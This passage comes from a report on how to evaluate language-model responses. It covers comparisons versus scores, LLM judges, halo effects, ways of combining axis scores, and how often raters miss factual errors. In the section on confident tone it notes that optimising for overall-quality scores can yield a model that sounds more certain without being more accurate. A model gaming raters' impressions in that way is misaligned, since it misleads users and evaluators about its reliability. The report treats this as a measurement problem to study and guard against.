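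The figures support that conclusion only weakly. If we treat the results as independent, the gap between two win rates has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the 0.7-point lead under scoring could easily be chance. The evidence that format matters is that the gap went from 5.9 points in one direction to 0.7 in the other. This 6.6-point change has a standard error of about 3.5, which puts it just short of the usual threshold for significance. Inferred ties explain little of the change. If scoring raised the tie rate from 31% to 41%, as in the 500 pairs, a 5.9-point gap would shrink only to about 5.

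The pattern was stronger when GPT-3.5 judged the responses. In a version with smaller reward models, the system trained on comparisons led by 47.3% to 43.9% when GPT-3.5 compared responses and trailed by 42.0% to 47.7% when GPT-3.5 scored them. But GPT-3.5 had also supplied the training feedback. If its scores have particular biases, a reward model trained on them will learn those biases, and GPT-3.5 will then give higher scores to responses that fit them. Human raters would not share those biases, so this result shows little about how people judge responses.

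In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) compared five human evaluation methods on chatbots that they had reason to think differed in quality. Crowd workers chose between two replies at each turn of a live conversation, or between two finished conversations, which were either between a chatbot and a person or between a chatbot and itself. Other workers talked to one chatbot, labelled each reply as engaging or not, and scored the whole conversation from 1 to 5. To get a win rate from these separate labels and scores, the researchers repeatedly drew random results for two chatbots and counted how often one was higher.

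The table shows the win rate of BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, when workers judged which partner they would prefer. The three alternatives were the same chatbot without a minimum reply length, a version with 90 million parameters, and a version without fine-tuning on dialogue.

| BlenderBot's advantage | Choose between replies | Choose between chats with people | Choose between self-chats | Label each reply | Score the conversation |
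|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer replies | 74% | 77% | 82% | 55% | 58% |
| More parameters | 49% | 56% | 55% | 59% | 60% |
| Fine-tuning on dialogue | 93% | 70% | 66% | 64% | 71% |

No method gave the clearest result in every comparison. Comparing whole conversations was best at detecting longer replies, and choosing between replies was best at detecting fine-tuning. Scoring whole conversations was slightly better for detecting size, but the differences between methods there are small enough to be chance, since each chatbot had only about 68 scored conversations.

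Some of the 93% comes from how Smith and colleagues counted. They left out the first turn and gave each conversation to whichever chatbot won more of the remaining turns. When every turn counts equally, BlenderBot's win rate is 80%, which is still the highest figure in that row. The same change lowers its win rate for longer replies from 74% to 63%.

A higher win rate also doesn't prove that a method is better. Smith and colleagues suggest that longer replies stand out when a worker sees two chatbots side by side. If users prefer longer replies, the comparison has detected something that separate scores missed. But if workers choose the longer reply because the difference is easy to see, the comparison exaggerates a quality that users of a single chatbot would hardly notice. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because nobody measured user satisfaction over time.

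Labels and scores also took less time to collect than comparisons, but they were less stable. Comparing replies took about 5.7 hours of work for each pair of chatbots and each question. Labels and scores took about 4.4 hours per chatbot and covered all three questions. At those rates, comparing the three pairs on all three questions took about 52 hours, while labeling and scoring all four chatbots took about 18. But labels and scores depended heavily on the day the workers gave them, so Smith and colleagues had to collect them for all four chatbots at the same time. If a developer compares a new model's scores from today with an old model's scores from last month, the difference may come from the raters rather than the models.

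These chatbots and Alpaca were far weaker than current models, and none of the later human studies described here repeats either test of which model wins.

### Evidence from LLM judges

Two studies from 2026 compared formats on a much larger scale, but with LLM judges instead of people. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of responses to Chatbot Arena prompts. GPT-5 scored each response from 0 to 100 and, separately, compared the two with a tie allowed. The two scores were equal for 59.8% of pairs, but GPT-5 called a tie on only 3.9% when it compared the responses directly.

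GPT-5 could detect a difference between the responses in many of the inferred ties. In 3,662 pairs with equal scores, the dataset's reference labels favoured one response. GPT-5 picked a winner in 97.9% of these pairs, and 78.5% of those picks matched the reference labels. Its accuracy was 66.3% where the reference labels were close and 94.1% where they were far apart. As in the GenArena test, though, a tie would always have counted as wrong on these pairs.

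*The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) studied LLM judges that choose training data. Three judges evaluated 15,406 responses to 4,000 prompts in five formats: accept or reject, a score from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, and two kinds of comparison. Several responses tied for the top rating on 77–78% of prompts with accept or reject, 60–66% with scores from 1 to 5, and 40–47% with scores from 0 to 100. A developer who keeps the best response to each prompt has to choose at random among those tied.

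The longest scale, 0–100, helped less than one might expect from its 101 values, because the judges used only 33 to 37 of them and mostly gave multiples of five. Gondara and colleagues measured how fine each scale was in practice by calculating how many equally used levels would produce the same spread of scores. One version of this measure is 1 divided by the probability that two random responses get the same score. For one judge that probability was 0.143, so its scale was equivalent to 1 / 0.143, or 7 levels. Across judges and two versions of the measure, the 0–100 scale was equivalent to 7 to 12 levels and the 1–5 scale to about 3 to 4.

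The choice of statistic could hide this loss. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree by counting the pairs of items they put in the same order and subtracting the pairs they put in opposite orders. Tau-a divides the result by the total number of pairs, while tau-b adjusts for ties. Suppose the correct order is a, b, c, and a judge accepts a and b and rejects c. The judge gets two pairs right and ties the third, so tau-a is 2/3 and tau-b is about 0.82. But a developer who uses these labels to find the best response will choose response a only half the time. Accept or reject was the best format for two of the three judges when measured by tau-b, but the worst for two when measured by tau-a.

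Gondara and colleagues then fine-tuned 66 models on data chosen in different ways and had four other LLM judges evaluate them. Data chosen by a judge often beat randomly chosen data, but no format produced detectably better models than another. Different formats mostly led to different selections. When the researchers kept a tenth of the data, the selections from two formats overlapped by 2% on average.

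The formats may still not work equally well. Models trained on accept-or-reject data did slightly worse than models trained on 1–5 data in all 12 comparisons across evaluation judges and amounts of data. With 300 test prompts, the experiment could reliably detect only win-rate differences of about 3 to 5 points or more, and it ruled out only differences larger than 6 to 11 points, depending on the evaluation judge.

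## Whether raters can keep relevance, usefulness and factuality apart

Separate scores for relevance, usefulness and factuality can show why a response did well, which a preference or a single score can't, but only if raters judge each quality by itself. If a rater who likes a response gives it high marks for everything, a developer learns little more from three scores than from one.

### Five scores for each response in HELM Instruct

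For *HELM Instruct*, Zhang and colleagues collected human scores for four models from 2023: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 1.3 and a Cohere model. For each response, raters answered one multiple-choice question on each of the framework's five axes, with five possible answers scored from 1 to 5. Raters also had guidelines with graded examples.

One group of 16 raters worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing website, and another through the company Scale AI. Each group gave each response two ratings. To qualify, the Mechanical Turk workers had to score within one point of the researchers on more than 85% of a set of test questions. This test is lenient on a five-point scale, because a rater who always answers 4 is within one point whenever the researchers' score is 3, 4 or 5.

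Zhang and colleagues measured agreement by correlating the scores of four evaluators (the two human groups and two LLM judges). Over all five axes, the correlation between any two evaluators ranged from 0.48 to 0.72. Evaluators disagreed most about conciseness and understandability. For understandability, this may be partly because many models were close to perfect, which left few real differences to agree on.

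The published analysis compares evaluators and does not report correlations between axes. The models' average scores suggest, though, that evaluators distinguished at least some of the axes. GPT-4 was strongest on helpfulness and completeness, while Claude scored highest on understandability and harmlessness. If evaluators had scored only a general impression, the same model should have led on every axis. This is weak evidence, because Claude's lead was often narrow and the averages include scores from LLM judges.

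*HELM Instruct* has no separate axis for relevance or factuality. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) reused three of its axes and added others, including correctness. Three trained raters scored each of 5,364 responses on six axes. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.28, but it was 0.47 for helpfulness and completeness, so the other four axes averaged about 0.19. All three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, and the alphas were low partly because raters often gave high scores.

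The correctness axis asked whether a response was factually accurate and addressed the input, so a low score could mean that the response was inaccurate, irrelevant or both. Even with careful raters, nobody can recover separate relevance and factuality scores from this combined score.

### Marking behaviours instead of giving scores

In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) tested ABC-Eval, a method in which raters mark specific behaviours. For each chatbot reply, the rater answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply is irrelevant or gets a fact wrong. The result is a rate, such as the share of replies that contain a factual error.

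Students held 400 conversations with four chatbots, and each conversation had about 15 chatbot replies. Paid raters then evaluated the conversations in four ways. They marked 16 behaviours, scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, scored whole conversations on the same qualities, and compared pairs of conversations on each quality, answering "neither" if they could not tell the two apart.

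Finch and colleagues divided the 16 behaviours into eight small tasks. For each task, raters practised on three conversations and saw explanations of their mistakes. Only those who did well on the last conversation could continue. In a pilot that grouped all the labels into three large tasks, agreement among graduate raters was 0.39. It rose to 0.50 in a second pilot with smaller tasks, although the two pilots used different conversations and each graduate group had only four raters.

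In the main study, a second rater also rated 100 of the conversations. Krippendorff's alpha was higher for most behaviour labels than for most scores or comparisons, and scores and comparisons had similar alphas. The difference may be partly due to training, which Finch and colleagues describe only for the behaviour labels.

They also tested how well each measure predicted the overall quality of a conversation. The students who held the conversations rated their quality, so no rater's general impression could affect both the measures and the quality ratings. Together, the behaviours predicted quality better than the scores or comparisons did. Common-sense errors were among the best single predictors, and irrelevance and lack of empathy also mattered. Factual knowledge and factual errors predicted quality poorly.

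Yet the chatbots differed clearly in how often they got facts wrong. The table shows how many of the six pairs of chatbots differed significantly at the 5% level under each method.

| Method | Relevance | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Marking behaviours | 2 (irrelevant replies) | 6 (factual errors) |
| Scoring each reply | 3 | 4 (informativeness) |
| Scoring whole conversations | 2 | 2 (informativeness) |
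| Comparing conversations | 0 | 1 (informativeness) |

The two methods that judge single replies had the advantage of a larger sample, because the 32 conversations per chatbot contained about 480 replies. If the statistical tests treated replies from the same conversation as independent, some differences will have reached significance too easily. For relevance, marking behaviours also did no better than giving scores.

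A developer who asked only about overall quality would have learned little about factual errors. But these were casual conversations with chatbots from 2022 or earlier, and someone asking about a drug dose would presumably care more about the facts. The final set of behaviour labels also took a median of 15.2 minutes per conversation, compared with 4.4 for comparisons and 2.8 for scoring whole conversations, though scoring every reply took longer still, at 19.9.

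### The halo effect and how to detect it

The halo effect is the tendency for a general impression to influence judgements of particular qualities. A rater who likes the neat steps in response B to the gym-shoe prompt may give it full marks for factuality without thinking about the freezer. The effect can also lower scores, as when a rater who dislikes the response's length marks down its relevance.

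A high correlation between relevance, usefulness and factuality scores is the usual sign of a halo effect, but the qualities themselves are also correlated. An irrelevant response is seldom useful, and a false one may be useless or harmful. Even perfect raters would therefore produce correlated scores, so an evaluator needs a way to tell how much of the correlation comes from the raters.

Having different raters score different axes helps. Suppose one person's relevance and usefulness scores correlate at 0.7, but the correlation falls to 0.3 when one person scores relevance and another scores usefulness. The lower figure can't include a single rater's general impression. It understates the real association, however, because people are inconsistent even on one axis. If two raters' scores on the same axis correlate at 0.5, for both relevance and usefulness, the standard correction is

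0.3 / √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.6

Raters' shared judgments of the qualities therefore correlate at about 0.6. The drop from 0.7 to 0.3 reflects factors specific to each rater. Part of it may be leniency, since a generous rater gives high scores on every quality. The evaluator can remove this effect by subtracting each rater's average score from their ratings.

Finch and colleagues' study allows a rough version of this comparison. Raters who scored whole conversations rated all eight qualities in one task, and those scores added little distinct information about overall quality. When raters scored single replies, each quality was a separate task, often done by a different rater, and the scores were more distinct. A halo effect could explain this difference, but judging one reply at a time may also have made the qualities easier to separate.

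Assigning a different rater to each quality can't reveal an impression that all the raters share. If most people trust a well-organised response, one rater will score it high for relevance and another will score it high for factuality. To detect this, an evaluator can change one quality and leave the rest of the response alone, for example by adding a false claim about detergent to response A, and show each version to different raters. Factuality scores should fall and relevance scores should stay the same. If factuality falls by 2 points and relevance by 0.5, the false claim has lowered relevance by a quarter as much as factuality. Usefulness is a worse test than relevance, because a false claim can make a response less useful.

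Spiliopoulou and colleagues checked raters' attention by altering some responses so that they deserved low scores on particular axes. They removed raters who repeatedly failed to give those low scores. The same responses could measure a halo effect if the evaluator also looked at scores on the axes that the alterations should not have affected.

Raters' explanations can also reveal that they confuse these criteria. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) asked three researchers to evaluate four current chatbots and explain their judgements. The evaluators often confused correctness with relevance and other criteria, and relied more on how an answer looked as the tasks became denser. A study of three people can't show how common this is, but all three were academics who work on communication technology, so expertise alone doesn't prevent it.

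### Correlations in recent human ratings

*Putting HUMANS first* (Gan, Held and Yang, 2026) collected ratings of 776 conversations with seven voice assistant models. Each participant talked to one randomly assigned model for ten minutes and then scored several qualities on a six-point scale. Task effectiveness had a correlation of 0.79 with response quality, 0.66 with understanding and 0.53 with naturalness.

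When Gan and colleagues averaged each model's scores, every correlation between them rose above 0.94. Averaging removes most of the variation between people and conversations, and a better model tends to be better at many things. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only seven models. Still, separate axes added little to the ranking of models, but they were more informative about single conversations.

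These ratings can't separate the halo effect from real association, because only one person rated each conversation. Comparing them with task results gives some evidence. In conversations where the assistant had to use tools such as a calendar, GPT-4o-mini-audio completed 56% of the required steps and Qwen3-Omni 37%, yet users rated their effectiveness almost equally, at 3.80 and 3.93. Across all seven models, effectiveness scores rose by about half a point for every ten percentage points more of steps completed, a trend that would put GPT-4o-mini-audio almost a point ahead.

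Users often complained that this model's voice changed or that its audio had glitches, which may have affected their view of how well it did the task. They may also have been right to call an assistant less effective when they couldn't hear it properly. GPT-5.2 sorted 621 complaints about all the models into categories; 43% mentioned a robotic or unnatural way of speaking, and only 5% mentioned incorrect or unreliable information. As in the 2022 study, factual errors seem to have had little effect on people's overall impression.

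In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) found a stronger pattern when crowd workers scored 200 written conversations on 18 qualities. Accuracy, usefulness, response quality and understanding fell into one cluster. Müller and colleagues call this a halo effect and recommend scoring fewer qualities. But the conversations were film recommendations between two people, and a recommendation that suits someone's taste is almost by definition both accurate and useful. Every conversation had at least four raters, so the data could show whether scores from the same rater correlate more strongly than scores from different raters, but the published analysis correlates only the combined scores.

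Scoring fewer qualities makes sense if the dropped quality really does vary with the others. If the scores correlate because of a halo effect, dropping factuality saves work but leaves the evaluator without any measure of it.

People can separate some qualities when they compare responses. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people talk to two chat models at once and compare them on four axes and overall. Raters called a tie in 10% of the overall comparisons, but in 65% of those on trust, ethics and safety. Under a pure halo effect, raters would have favored the overall winner on every axis, but in at least 55% of comparisons they picked an overall winner and called a tie on trust, ethics and safety.

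The high tie rate doesn't show that raters could judge factuality, because the trust axis combined reliability with ethics and safety. Petrova and colleagues chose their axes by factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers are correlated in a pilot study. This method avoids asking raters for distinctions they don't make. But if raters in the pilot can't tell accuracy from polish, factor analysis may put both on the same axis.

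In *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025), human reviewers' scores for several qualities of AI-written feedback rose and fell together, while an LLM judge's scores were almost uncorrelated for most pairs of qualities. The LLM judge may have distinguished the qualities better, but random scores would also be uncorrelated, so a low correlation alone doesn't prove good judgement.

### The risk of choosing questions that are easy to agree on

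Evaluators can try several wordings of a question and keep the one that produces the most agreement. Li, Weston and Roller (2019) did this for comparisons of whole conversations in *ACUTE-EVAL*, testing 13 wordings and measuring what share of raters gave the most common answer. For interestingness, agreement was 69.6% when raters were asked which speaker was more boring, and 86.7% when they were told to suppose that one speaker was interesting and the other boring, then asked which was more interesting.

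Each figure came from roughly 20 answers about a single pair of conversations, so the difference of 17 points has a standard error of about 13, and the highest-scoring wording may have come out ahead by chance. Random answers from 20 raters would also score about 59% on average, not 50%, because the measure counts whichever answer is more common.

The choice of conversations is a more serious problem, because Li and colleagues deliberately picked pairs in which a person was clearly better than a weak, repetitive chatbot. Raters reached 100% agreement on one question about which speaker was more knowledgeable, but they could have reached the same answer just by noticing the repetition. Li and colleagues warn that high agreement doesn't guarantee that raters understand a question as the researcher intended.

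Suppose an evaluator tests two wordings of the factuality question on the gym-shoe responses: "Which response sounds better informed?" and "Which response makes fewer false claims?" Nearly everyone would probably choose B for the first, because it is longer and explains each step. Raters would disagree on the second, because only some would notice the mistake about the freezer. If the evaluator kept the first wording because raters agreed on it more, they would be asking about style instead of factuality.

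A better test uses pairs in which the qualities conflict, such as a polished response with a known error and a plain response without the error. The evaluator can then choose the wording that most often leads raters to the right answer.

Raters answering the final questions in ACUTE-Eval did distinguish between some qualities. They compared two chatbots that chose from ready-made replies, one with access to Wikipedia and one without, against a third that wrote its own replies with help from Wikipedia. On engagement, the chatbot with access beat the third in 63% of comparisons and the one without access in 64%. On knowledge, the figures were 70% and 54%. Raters who used only a general impression would have had no reason to favour the chatbot with access more when the question was about knowledge.

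### Combining the scores

Evaluators must often turn separate scores into a single decision, such as which response to use. For example, response C might score 5 for relevance and usefulness but 2 for factuality, while response D scores 4 on all three.

| Rule | C (5, 5, 2) | D (4, 4, 4) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 4.0 | 4.0 | Tie |
| Weighted average, factuality counts for half | 3.5 | 4.0 | D |
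| At least 3 for factuality, then average | Rejected | 4.0 | D |
| Separate scores | 5, 5, 2 | 4, 4, 4 | No single winner |

Averaging lets a high score on one axis make up for a low score on another. This is reasonable when the user can make the same trade, for example by accepting a less detailed answer that is more to the point, but not when a false claim makes the whole response unsafe to use.

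A halo effect also changes what the average of the three scores measures. If raters score both relevance and usefulness by their general impression, G, and give factuality a separate score, F, the average is (2G + F) / 3. The general impression then counts twice as much as factuality, although the evaluator meant to weight the three qualities equally.

Weighting can put more emphasis on factuality. If factuality has weight w and the other two axes share the rest equally, C scores 5 − 3w and D scores 4, so D wins whenever w is above one third. But high scores on the other axes can still offset a serious error. With half the weight on factuality, a response that scores 5, 5 and 1 ties with one that scores 3, 3 and 3. A response that scores 5, 5 and 2 loses to one that scores 3, 3 and 3 only if factuality has more than two thirds of the weight.

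An evaluator could instead estimate the weights from how well each axis predicts overall quality. But in Finch and colleagues' study, factual errors predicted overall quality poorly, so weights estimated this way would have almost ignored them. Such weights reflect what people notice, which may differ from what a developer needs to prevent.

**A minimum standard** rejects C however useful it is, which suits qualities where failure is unacceptable. The rating format can reflect this. For example, the chatbot test in *Autorubric* (2026) records factual accuracy as yes or no but rates helpfulness and naturalness on ordered scales.

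The evaluator has to apply the minimum score to each response before averaging. Suppose the minimum for factuality is 3, and a model scores 5 on 90 responses and 1 on the other 10. Its average is 4.6, but a tenth of its responses fail. A model that scores 4 every time has a lower average but no failures.

A cut-off also makes small rating errors more important, because one point can decide whether a response passes. Suppose a response deserves a 3 for factuality, the lowest passing score, but each rater has a 20% chance of giving it a 2. With one rater, the chance of wrongly rejecting it is 20%. With three independent raters, the chance is 49% if any one of them can reject it, and about 10% if rejection takes two. Letting any one rater reject a response may still be right where a missed error would do serious harm.

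Reporting the axes separately keeps the most information and lets readers apply their own priorities. In Petrova and colleagues' study, Grok 3 ranked second of 28 models on task performance and reasoning but eighth on communication style. Someone who wants help with a proof and someone who wants a pleasant conversation could reasonably choose different models. But developers can also advertise whichever axis makes their model look best, so an evaluator who has to pick a winner should set the rule for choosing one before seeing the scores.

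When responses must meet a minimum score on each of several axes, the share that passes depends on how much the failures overlap. Suppose 90% of a model's responses meet the minimum on each of three axes. If the same responses fail on every axis, 90% pass all three. If the failures are independent, about 73% pass, and if they never overlap, 70% do. A halo effect can make failures overlap more than they should, because raters overlook the one bad quality in a response they like. This overstates the share of responses that are acceptable on every axis.

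## Whether raters' scores match the facts

A minimum score for factuality protects users only if raters give low scores to responses that are wrong. To test whether they do, the evaluator needs responses with known errors.

### Answers with deliberate errors

Wu and Aji (2025), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 write six versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress: a correct one, one with a minor factual error, one with several minor errors, one with several major errors, one with a few spelling mistakes and one with many grammatical mistakes. Each version came in two lengths, about 100 and 50 words. Wu and Aji read all the answers and edited those that lacked the intended flaws.

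Minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers, while major errors were false facts and bad advice. The answer about stress that contained major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a supposed combination of flute-playing and yoga.

Comparing every pair of the 12 answers to each question, in both orders, took 5,280 comparisons. The 377 crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who made them had to wait 20 seconds before submitting each one. Twenty people with at least a master's degree judged a sample of 200 comparisons after two tutorials. Wu and Aji call these people experts but did not choose them for knowledge of particular subjects. GPT-4 and Claude-1 also judged the answers. The table gives Elo ratings for six of the 12 versions.

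| Version | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, half the length | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| One minor error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| Several minor errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Many grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

Crowd workers rated long answers with several major errors 55 points above short correct ones, which corresponds to a win rate of about 58% when a tie counts as half a win. They rated the answers with major errors about the same as ungrammatical ones. Both LLM judges rated answers with major errors below short correct answers but above ungrammatical ones, and they preferred answers with several minor errors to short correct ones. Only the experts rated answers with major errors well below both short correct answers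 and ungrammatical ones.

Some preference for longer answers is reasonable, because the criteria included level of detail. A user may learn more from a full answer with one invented name than from a correct answer half as long. The preference is much harder to justify when the longer answer has about three major errors.

In Wu and Aji's study, crowd workers usually picked a winner, calling a tie in only 9% of comparisons against 20% for the experts. This counts against the paper's description of the human raters as indecisive, which it based on their ratings staying close to the starting value of 1000. But the crowd workers' choices had little to do with other raters' choices (kappa between crowd workers and experts was 0.08). Even when a correct answer faced one of the same length with several major errors, the crowd's ratings imply a win rate of only 59% for the correct one. The experts'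 ratings imply 83%, although each version appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons, so its win rate has a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

### Asking about accuracy separately

Wu and Aji then asked for separate judgements of accuracy, helpfulness and language, and calculated an Elo rating for each. They call this the Multi-Elo Rating System. These are the ratings for accuracy:

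| Version | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1056 | 1180 | 1200 |
| Correct, half the length | 963 | 1040 | 1158 |
| Several minor errors | 1036 | 1044 | 993 |
| Several major errors | 1030 | 963 | 794 |

Asking about accuracy helped GPT-4, which now rated short correct answers above those with several minor errors. It did not help the crowd workers, who still rated answers with several major errors above short correct ones. The gap grew from 55 points to 67, although length should not have affected a rating of accuracy.

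Lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because raters could doubt the ten cups of coffee without looking anything up. The crowd workers also did poorly on language, which they could judge just by reading. They rated correct answers only 45 points above ungrammatical ones, so many of them were probably not reading carefully.

The design may also have made the task harder for people than for GPT-4. GPT-4 answered a separate query for each of the three qualities, while people rated all three on one screen, where the halo effect could influence their answers. When GPT-4 judged all three qualities in one query, it rated an answer with a minor error as more accurate than a short correct one (1221 to 1146). With separate queries, it had ranked the short correct answer higher. Wu and Aji did not test whether people would do better if they judged only accuracy.

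### How a confident tone hides errors

A rater who doesn't check a claim has to judge it by how it sounds. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an assertive tone makes errors harder to notice. They gave five models hidden instructions to respond authoritatively or cautiously, and compared these responses with ones written without such instructions. The prompts asked for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to advice.

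Crowd workers marked whether each response contained a factual error. The researchers carefully marked a smaller sample to estimate how many responses actually contained one. The table excludes refusals.

| Tone | Crowd workers found an error | Authors found an error | Crowd rate as a share of authors' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
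| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The assertive responses were the least accurate by the authors' count, but an evaluator with only the crowd's labels would conclude that they were the most accurate.

The authors' figures appear to rest on only about 50 to 60 responses for each tone, so their order could be due to chance. The evidence that tone affects what crowd workers notice is somewhat better, because the gap between the two groups of raters grew by 17 percentage points from cautious to assertive responses, with a standard error of about 8.

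However, the cautious responses were also shorter and made fewer claims, so their errors may have been easier to find. Showing raters the same false claim in two tones would better isolate the effect of tone.

The crowd's low error rate is partly due to how Hosking and colleagues combined labels. Four workers marked each response, and the most common answer became its label. If each worker independently has a 30% chance of noticing an error, at least one of the four will notice it 76% of the time, but the combined label will include it only about 22% of the time, counting an even split as half. For factuality, investigating every reported error makes more sense than letting three raters who missed an error outvote the one who found it.

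Overall quality scores are no substitute for checking facts. In a separate experiment, Hosking and colleagues found that factual errors lowered these scores much less than refusals did. Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality. A developer who optimises for such scores could end up with a model that sounds more certain without being right more often.

### What people expect from a model

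Beliefs about a model can influence ratings before anyone reads a response. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 162 American participants to one of six GPT or Claude models. A web page then described the model accurately, as a stronger model from the same family, or as a weaker one. Some people using GPT-3.5 were told they had GPT-5.

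Before using the model, people who had read an inflated description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, against 4.79 for those who had read an understated one, a difference of 0.66 standard deviations. For usefulness and ease of use, the difference was 0.43 standard deviations. After participants worked with the model to create an image, write a message to an employer and invent humorous acronyms, the two groups' impressions were closer but still differed.

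Morabito and colleagues then looked at what predicted the change in each person's impressions. A rating one standard deviation higher for how well the model had met expectations was associated with a change of 0.47 standard deviations in usefulness and ease of use, and 0.50 in perceived intelligence. The quality of the finished work did not significantly predict either change (−0.01 and 0.11).

This contrast is less striking than it looks. A change in impressions is almost by definition a comparison of experience with expectations, and the same person reported both. The quality scores came from an LLM judge whose correlation with human raters was only about 0.30, roughly the same as the correlation between human raters, and noise in those scores would make any real relationship look weaker. With 162 people, the observed correlation of 0.11 is also compatible with a true value of up to about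 0.26.

The random assignment gives stronger evidence that descriptions affect impressions. Participants rated a model after a session, not the accuracy of single responses, so the size of the effect may be different for accuracy ratings. But hiding model names takes little effort and removes the most obvious source of expectations. Chatbot Arena already hides them until visitors have voted, although a visitor who recognises a model's style may still have expectations about it.

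### Whether an explanation helps

Many responses explain their answer, which should help raters check it. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Justified or Just Convincing?* with 19 undergraduates and 40 competition-level maths problems. Half of the proposed answers were wrong. Each student judged eight answers without an explanation and eight with the model's full working.

The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer, and 80.9% when they also saw the working. With roughly 145 judgements in each condition, the difference of 2.7 percentage points has a standard error of about 4.5 points. The true effect could range from a loss of about 12 points to a gain of 6. The study therefore doesn't show that seeing the working harms people's judgement, but it makes a large benefit unlikely for people who can solve the problems themselves.

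LLM judges that had to respond immediately gained much more from the explanation, going from 55.0% to 84.8%. When they could reason first, they reached 85.0% without it. This suggests that explanations mainly help raters who have not worked out the answer themselves. These raters are also the easiest to mislead with a plausible explanation of a wrong answer.

Maths differs from most factual questions because the problem contains everything needed to check the answer. No amount of reasoning about the gym-shoe response will establish whether a freezer kills bacteria. Zhu and colleagues tried several ways of rewriting explanations of factual answers, but tested them only with LLM judges. Clearer wording gave no consistent benefit. Accuracy rose by 2.6 to 8.6 points when a stronger model checked each claim and the rewritten explanation included its verdicts. (This measure gives equal weight to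 right and wrong answers, and to those that were easy and hard to judge without an explanation.)

An explanation may even discourage people from checking the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI system's verdicts on factual claims, with two documents of evidence for each claim. Of those given no real explanation of the verdict, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55–57% of those given one.

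### Ways to check facts

Raters need outside information to judge factuality, but not relevance. An evaluator can let raters search for it, give them sources, break responses into individual claims, or recruit experts. None of these studies compares all four methods on the same responses.

**Raters might not search** even when they are allowed to. Hosking and colleagues told their crowd workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, yet the workers missed most of the errors. The published pay rates imply that the median worker spent less than three minutes on each pair of responses, including the time needed to read the prompt and both responses and look for several other kinds of error.

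Raters do better when searching is the whole task. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), crowd workers checked single sentences from 1,918 Gemini responses, mostly by searching the web. Individual workers matched the verdicts of trained fact-checkers 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote raised this to 80.6%. In a later round, after the same pool of workers had gained practice, individual accuracy was 82.7%.

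They also seem to have worked more slowly. Raters completed about 25 ratings an hour in the first round and an average of 13 an hour in the later experiments, though the later figure includes workers who had AI assistance. Some of the improvement may therefore come from spending more time on each sentence.

**Giving raters sources** makes them more likely to look at evidence. In Warren and colleagues' study, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas in earlier studies only 10–28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. Participants accepted the AI system's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right, but still accepted it 35.7% of the time when it was wrong. The study had no group without documents, so it can't show how much the evidence helped.

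Jain and colleagues did have such a comparison, on 280 sentences that their AI fact-checker was unsure about. Workers who searched for themselves were right 69.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for those who also saw the fact-checker's search results and selected quotations. Adding its reasoning and verdict made workers more accurate when the verdict was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Among the more practised workers, the quotations made no significant difference, and seeing the fact-checker's full output, including its confidence, lowered accuracy.

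**Checking claims one by one** gives each rater a narrower question. In *DEER* (2025), two people with a master's degree or similar experience judged whether the cited sources supported 100 claims from AI-written reports. Their agreement was high (kappa 0.80), but a claim that matches its source can still be false.

The method is also slow. At 4.6 minutes a sentence, a ten-sentence response takes one rater about 46 minutes. If each verdict has an 82.7% chance of being right and mistakes are independent, a rater will judge all ten sentences correctly only 15% of the time. An evaluator can learn more in the same time by checking a random sample of claims from many responses and reporting the share that are false than by trying to certify whole responses.

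**Experts** may recognise errors that others would not think to look up, but they may not check carefully. Wu and Aji's experts spent about two minutes on each comparison and rated answers with one minor error as more accurate than short correct ones. *DeepFact* (2026) describes even PhD-level specialists as unreliable when they check claims in AI-written research reports without help. The fact-checkers who supplied the reference verdicts for Jain and colleagues were trained in verification, which may matter more than a degree when the facts are available online.

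An AI fact-checker can help identify which sentences people should check. Jain and colleagues built one that was 87.7% accurate overall but only 60.5% accurate on the 280 sentences where its verdict was uncertain. Having people check just those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when they also saw the search results and quotations.

### When a separate factuality score is useful

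If raters can't check facts, a separate factuality score is mostly a second measure of how convincing the response sounds. Let e be the share of claims that are false, d the share of false claims that raters catch, and f the share of true claims that they wrongly mark as false. Then

share marked false = e × d + (1 − e) × f

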